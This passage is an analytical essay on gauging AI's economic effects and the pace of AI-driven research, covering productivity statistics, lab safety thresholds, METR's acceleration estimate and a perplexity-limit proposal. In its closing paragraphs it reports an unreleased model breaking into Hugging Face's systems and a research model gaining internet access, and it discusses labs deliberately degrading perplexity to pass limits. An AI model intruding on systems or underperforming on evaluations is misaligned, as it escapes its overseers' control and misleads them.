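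Something similar, though much milder, may be happening now. *The Nightly* notes that tighter immigration policy has removed workers from low-productivity sectors such as farming and construction. Imagine 100 workers, of whom 90 produce $60 an hour and ten produce $20, for an average of $56. If five of the lower-output workers leave, the average rises by more than 3 per cent, to about $58, even though no worker is producing more than before.

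The economist Erik Brynjolfsson read the earlier figures as the start of a take-off. Fortune (2026) reported in February that he estimated productivity growth of roughly 2.7 per cent in 2025, almost double the average of the past decade, and thought the economy was beginning to benefit from its investment in AI. The numbers available at the time encouraged this reading, because officials had just cut their estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, and forecasters were tracking growth of 3.7 per cent for the fourth quarter. Brown's chart now shows 0.2 per cent for that quarter, which lowers growth over the year to December by nearly a point but the average for 2025 by only about 0.2 points. Brynjolfsson may still be right, as productivity has been growing faster since 2019 than in the decade before. But by the formula above, a point or so of extra growth should take years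 to establish.

The fall in labour's share fits the predictions of Nordhaus's model better. The *International Business Times* reported in December 2026 that employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, putting 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The BLS figure, which covers a narrower part of the economy, is also at a record low, 52.7 per cent. But Nordhaus found that labour's share had been falling since about 2000, long before companies had useful language models, and economists still disagree about why. Profits can rise for reasons unrelated to automation. If capital's share kept rising by half a percentage point a year, it would take sixty years to rise from 50 to 80 per cent.

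The 2025 definition by Brynjolfsson and his colleagues uses TFP, which is the slowest of the statistics to arrive. Wichita Liberty's *America's Economic Engine Is Still Running* reports officially estimated TFP growth of 0.8 per cent in 2025 and an average of 1.0 per cent a year since 2019. Tripling that average would mean growth of 3 per cent a year. The 2025 figure is rough because the BLS initially divides capital into 6 kinds of asset instead of the usual 90.

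### How much has AI added so far?

A more direct approach is to estimate AI's own contribution. The best-known attempt is Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Using Hulten's theorem, he multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would take on within ten years, about 4.6 per cent by value, by the average cost saving on them, about 14 per cent. This gives a TFP gain of about two thirds of a per cent over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

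Estimates based on the theorem vary widely. *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Anthropic, 2025) used Anthropic's own model to estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken people without help. It then applied the theorem and estimated that the AI of the time could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth for a decade. Even allowing for the difference between labour productivity and TFP, that is more than ten times Acemoglu's figure. The estimate leaves out the time people spend checking the work, and it comes from a company that sells the product. Acemoglu's figure rests on experiments with the chatbots of 2023, so it is now better evidence of what looked reasonable in 2024 than of what AI will do.

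National statistics can't yet show which of these estimates is right. An effect of 0.07 points a year is far smaller than the usual revisions to the data. An effect of more than a point should become visible, but only once most firms have adopted the technology. In December 2025, Kishtainy judged that AI's contribution to productivity had so far been modest.

Investment offers a hint about what technology companies expect from AI. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, note that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025, and that forecasters expect about twice that in 2026. Firms spending on this scale risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Wachter and Wachter infer that the firms are preparing for a boom that would multiply productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. If that sector's sales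 were 2 per cent of GDP, Hulten's theorem would imply a gain of roughly 2 per cent in total output, and more if the sector grew along the way. Investment is harder to fake than a press release, but it reflects only what investors believe, and they have been wrong before.

GDP also misses what people get from AI without paying for it. Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that generative AI was worth $97 billion to American consumers in 2024, beyond what they paid. They asked people how much money they would want to give it up for a month, and multiplied the average by the number of users. The total is about a third of one per cent of GDP, which is large for a two-year-old product but not revolutionary. Such survey answers are less reliable when no one has to follow through on them, so researchers sometimes enforce some of the offers.

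There is no reliable estimate of how many lives AI has saved, and most medical uses are too new to allow one. Some of the best evidence comes from breast screening. The MASAI trial in Sweden, with more than 100,000 women, found in 2025 that radiologists working with AI detected 29 per cent more cancers than those working without it. Some of those cancers would never have killed anyone, and doctors would have found others in time anyway. The effect on deaths will take many years to appear. A drug discovered with AI this year will probably not reach patients until the 2030s. By then, several other innovations could also be credited with saving the same patients.

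### Which statistics can confirm and which could warn

| Indicator | Moves early? | False alarms | Prompt? | Easy to game? | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | No | Investment booms | Within a month, then revised | Hard for one firm | Confirming explosive growth |
| TFP growth | No | Measurement errors, business cycles | A year or more | Hard | Confirming a slower transition |
| Capital's share of income | Possibly | Many, since it was rising already | Quarterly | Somewhat, through accounting | Supporting evidence |
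| AI investment | Yes | Bubbles | Quarterly | Costly to fake | Warning |
| Real interest rates | Yes, if investors are right | Many other causes | Daily | Hard | Weak warning |
| Unpriced consumer benefit | Somewhat | Few, but imprecise | When someone runs a survey | Through the wording | Confirming a gain in welfare |
| Lives saved | No | Double counting | Years late | Through the choice of counterfactual | Confirming a gain in health |

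The statistics available early measure spending or opinion rather than the outcomes people care about, which can only be measured later. Investment is the best warning in the table, because companies must build data centres before anyone can use them, as they once had to build ammonia plants. But investment would also have given a strong warning during Britain's railway boom, and railways never came close to dominating the country's growth.

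Given that record, rising investment is a reason to monitor AI more closely but a poor trigger for drastic action. If AI spending doubled, a government could sensibly pay for more frequent surveys of how firms use the technology, which would cost little if the boom turned out to be a bubble. Waiting for TFP growth to treble before acting would avoid almost every false alarm. But by the formula above, if TFP growth rose from 1 to 3 per cent, the government would have to wait about four years after the change began, plus the year that statisticians need.

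## Speed of research as a threshold and warning sign

Productivity statistics can take years to show a change, so the companies that build advanced AI also watch the speed of their own research. Their safety frameworks, published policies on when a company must strengthen its precautions, include thresholds for research speed.

The thresholds compare present research with the pace of earlier years. If a company's models now improve as much in one year as they used to in two, its research has doubled in speed. Estimates of counterfactual timing work in much the same way. Suppose AI tools make research v times as fast for T years. Without the tools, the company would have needed vT years to get as far, so losing them would have meant a delay of:

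$$d = (v-1)\,T$$

A company that does research at double speed gains an extra year of progress every year, so after three years it is three years ahead of where it would have been. AI Impacts also measured advances in years of progress at the earlier rate, but it was looking for sudden jumps, whereas this lead grows steadily.

### The thresholds and what they trigger

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 8 July, sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. Its threshold for automated research is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The threshold is also met if the company were to "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities", meaning two years of progress at the baseline rate in one year.

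Progress of this kind compounds, so doubling its speed squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, which together make training effectively nine times larger. Fitting two such years of progress into one would make it 81 times larger.

The speed of research has to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it saw, over at least three generations of models, before AI helped much. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and research must seem likely to accelerate even more if the trend continues.

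Anthropic has reworded this threshold twice since February, when it referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers thought this could mean doubling the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic (2026) explained in April that it meant doubling progress itself. The July revision dealt with a harder case, in which progress would have slowed to half its old speed but AI tools keep it at the old speed. AI has then doubled progress compared with a world without the tools, but progress is no faster than it was in the past. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the trend might just be continuing. Its threshold is therefore stricter than a delay counterfactual, and the company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

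Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to pause. The company plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats from its staff and its own systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behavior, and externally reviewed risk reports. It has a more demanding list of recommendations for the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay development only in some circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

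OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. AI reaches the Critical level for self-improvement if it can do research better than the best human scientists, or if new generations of models arrive five times as fast as before for several months. OpenAI won't release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, safeguards must also "sufficiently minimize the associated risks during development".

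OpenAI had not worked out what those safeguards would be. Fortune reported in July 2026 that the company had pledged to pause development at that point until it found better controls. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model continues. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The company was still working on a framework to make the practice a formal rule.

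A fivefold speed-up is a late trigger, because seven months at that speed would produce almost three years of progress before anyone had to act. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a LessWrong post, makes this objection and adds that OpenAI never defined a "generational" improvement or "several months", and that self-improvement was the only category in the GPT-5.5 report that no outside evaluator had checked. The post suggests halting when AI succeeds half of the time at tasks that take people two months. That would be easier to check, though designing enough two-month tasks would be expensive.

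### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from its July internal records and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the work in each category. A separate copy of Claude then graded that work on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works entirely by itself).

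Claude "leads" when it does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. It did not reach AL5 on any of the work measured, but over 90 per cent of that work was at least a collaboration between people and AI.

The rise is too steep for modest grading errors to explain. The level is less certain, because the same family of models did the work, studied it and graded it. If Claude tends to overrate its own part, nothing in this procedure would correct for that. Drawing the list from one month's records also fixes what counts as research, much as Karnofsky's wages test fixed its list at the jobs of 2016.

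Even an accurate share would not reveal how much faster research had become. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and the other work took as long as before, the whole would be only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). This is an application of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets. Research cannot double in speed while more than half of the work still takes as long as before. In practice, the steps that people and AI do together probably get faster too, so the overall speedup could exceed 1.35.

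The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human code review had become the new constraint. Choosing what to do next might also stay with people. At difficult points in real research sessions, Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Anthropic's staff estimated in an internal survey that AI made them about four times as productive. According to tokenfeed, the company thinks the true gain is somewhat lower and says that doubling overall progress this way would take roughly ten times the gain it observes. That implies researchers would need to be about forty times as productive. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It guesses that researchers working about five times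 as fast would be enough, and understands that a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would put the figure at around eight.

A simple formula shows what they disagree about. If researchers become x times as fast, suppose that progress speeds up by a factor of:

$$v = x^{a}$$

The exponent a is close to 1 if progress depends almost entirely on researchers' effort, and close to 0 if it depends mostly on other things, such as the computing power available for experiments. Each estimate of the speed-up needed for doubling implies a value of a, and that value determines the effect of the fourfold gain in the survey.

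| Estimate | Speed-up of researchers needed to double progress | Implied a | Progress if researchers are four times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5 | 0.43 | 1.8 times the old rate |
| AI Futures Project, as Redwood understands it | 8 | 0.33 | 1.6 times |
| Anthropic | 40 | 0.19 | 1.3 times |

The same survey answer can therefore mean that Anthropic is close to its threshold or a long way from it. Better surveys would not settle this, because the disagreement is about how much extra effort helps when computing power is limited.

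### Measuring the speed directly

The best independent evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of work inside the company, where its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR took no payment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings.

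METR used a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, to compare how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025. The rate since then was 1.9 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. A year of data was therefore enough to show that progress had probably sped up, but not whether it had doubled. Detecting a similar change in productivity statistics would take far longer.

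Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain it, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The remaining 20 per cent affects the threshold. If the causes are additive, a rate of 1.9 consists of 1 from the old trend, 0.72 from AI and 0.18 from everything else. Without AI the rate would have been 1.18, so AI has made progress about 1.6 times as fast, not 1.9. On the same assumptions, the measured rate would have to reach about 2.7 before progress was double what it would have been without AI. METR would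 not be surprised by a true figure of 3 or 1.3.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the assessment put the central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in that version implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the July models had plausibly already crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

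On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the company's share prospectus. The October version warned that Anthropic might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. A week later the company added that this had already occurred. The November version based the decision that the threshold had been met on what Anthropic expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had reported that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

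Acting on expectations makes sense if the purpose is to warn. Benchmark scores show the results of research already done, so a company that waits for them will always be late. But outsiders can check a forecast only if they can see it, and Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's report. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publication could help other developers. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, had warned in January that public knowledge of automated research depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies.

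### Mathematics as a test case

Outsiders can check the speed of research in mathematics, because proofs are either right or wrong and anyone can read them. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 LessWrong post by djbinder, examines the 100 open problems that mathematical papers mention most often and finds that 32 were resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the most in any earlier year was four.

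At the average pace of 1992–2025, 32 problems would have taken more than 34 years, so by Anthropic's method of counting years, mathematics moved at least 68 times as fast. It moved 16 times as fast as in the best earlier year.

Neither figure describes mathematics as a whole. Counting mentions measures prestige, as do patent citations and expert panels, and AI companies have good reason to aim at famous problems. Progress on these could therefore be much faster than on the thousands of questions that few people have heard of. The list also has only 68 problems left. At the recent pace, they would run out in about thirteen months, and the measure would stop working.

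The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is the most famous of the solved problems. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The next day, the community that maintains Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check, certified the proof as correct.

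Few achievements could rank higher on prestige, and this one probably also ranks very high on timing. If every problem on the list had been equally likely to be solved, the record of 1992–2025 implies that each had a chance of less than 1 per cent a year, with an average wait of more than a century. The hypothesis had already been open for 167 years, so it was presumably harder than most.

The proof so far ranks near zero on output and lives saved. One reason is that people had already been acting as if the hypothesis were true. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller found a fast test for prime numbers that is always correct if a generalised version of the hypothesis holds. Instead of waiting for a proof, programmers used a randomised variant with a negligible chance of error, and they will probably go on using it. The methods behind the proof may turn out to be useful for something else,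 but the gains would then appear in growth statistics under that application.

### The dispute over perplexity

Some measures avoid converting progress into years and use the ability of the models themselves. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would move over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

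$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1} \times \frac{1}{p_2} \times \dots \times \frac{1}{p_N}\right)^{1/N}$$

Each p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, in a text of N words. (Models really predict pieces of words.) If a model gives three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product of their inverses is 2 × 4 × 8 = 64, and the perplexity is its cube root, 4. The model is then as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

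Perplexity is useful because different companies can calculate it on the same text, and because it keeps changing after models have mastered particular tasks. The second advantage matters because rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests have saturated, meaning that models score too well for the tests to tell them apart.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Models learn to predict text in the first stage of training, but reinforcement learning can make them much better at research without improving their predictions. A limit on perplexity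 would therefore restrict the first stage but not reinforcement learning.

The gaming problem is worse than with an ordinary benchmark because a limit would give companies a reason to score badly, and making a model worse at predicting text is easier than making it better.

According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI's proposal would use perplexity alongside other tests. This partly answers Kaplan's objection, but it brings back the problem of combining measures, since the companies would have to agree on what to do when the tests give conflicting results. Perplexity seems useful for tracking progress over time but unsuitable as the sole basis for a limit.

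### How the measures compare

The measures differ on the same four tests as the economic statistics.

| Measure | Lead time | False alarms | Can outsiders measure it? | Easy to game? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research that AI leads | Long | Likely, if slow human steps still set the pace | Only with inside access | Yes, through the list of tasks and the grader |
| Speed of progress on benchmarks | Short, since scores follow the research | Some, from new methods or more computing power | Partly, for released models | Somewhat, by training for the tests |
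| Expected speed of progress | Longest | As many as there are bad forecasts | No | Yes |
| Famous problems solved | Fairly long | Many, if companies concentrate on them | Yes | Yes, through the choice of problems |
| Perplexity | Fairly long | Few, but it can miss advances | Yes, with access to the model | Very, under a limit |

The measures that change earliest tend to be the hardest for outsiders to check. Letting evaluators like METR see the forecasts would help, provided they can say publicly whether the evidence supports the company's decision.

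### From faster research to wider change

Faster research has a wider effect only if its results get through every later step, and in most sciences the first obstacle is experiments. Suppose a drug takes two years to design and eight years to test on patients. If AI designs it ten times as fast, the drug arrives after 8.2 years instead of 10. Even instant design would leave eight years of trials.

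AI research is unusual because researchers can run nearly all of its experiments on computers. A doubling in its speed is therefore weak evidence that research in medicine or materials science will soon double in speed too. It is better evidence that AI models will keep improving quickly, which may eventually help those fields. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though most of its evidence came from tasks with clear answers.

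Other people must adopt the results of research, which took decades for steam, electricity and Mendel's work on inheritance. A research threshold could therefore be met many years before the research affects output or life expectancy. To someone forecasting economic growth, it would look like a false alarm until then.

The delay may be much shorter for harm, which a model can cause before anyone buys or adopts it. In August 2026 OpenAI changed several safety practices after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and after the company decided that another model, Astra, might have reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days in September, after a research model gained limited access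 to the internet. Neither response depended on a measurement of research speed.
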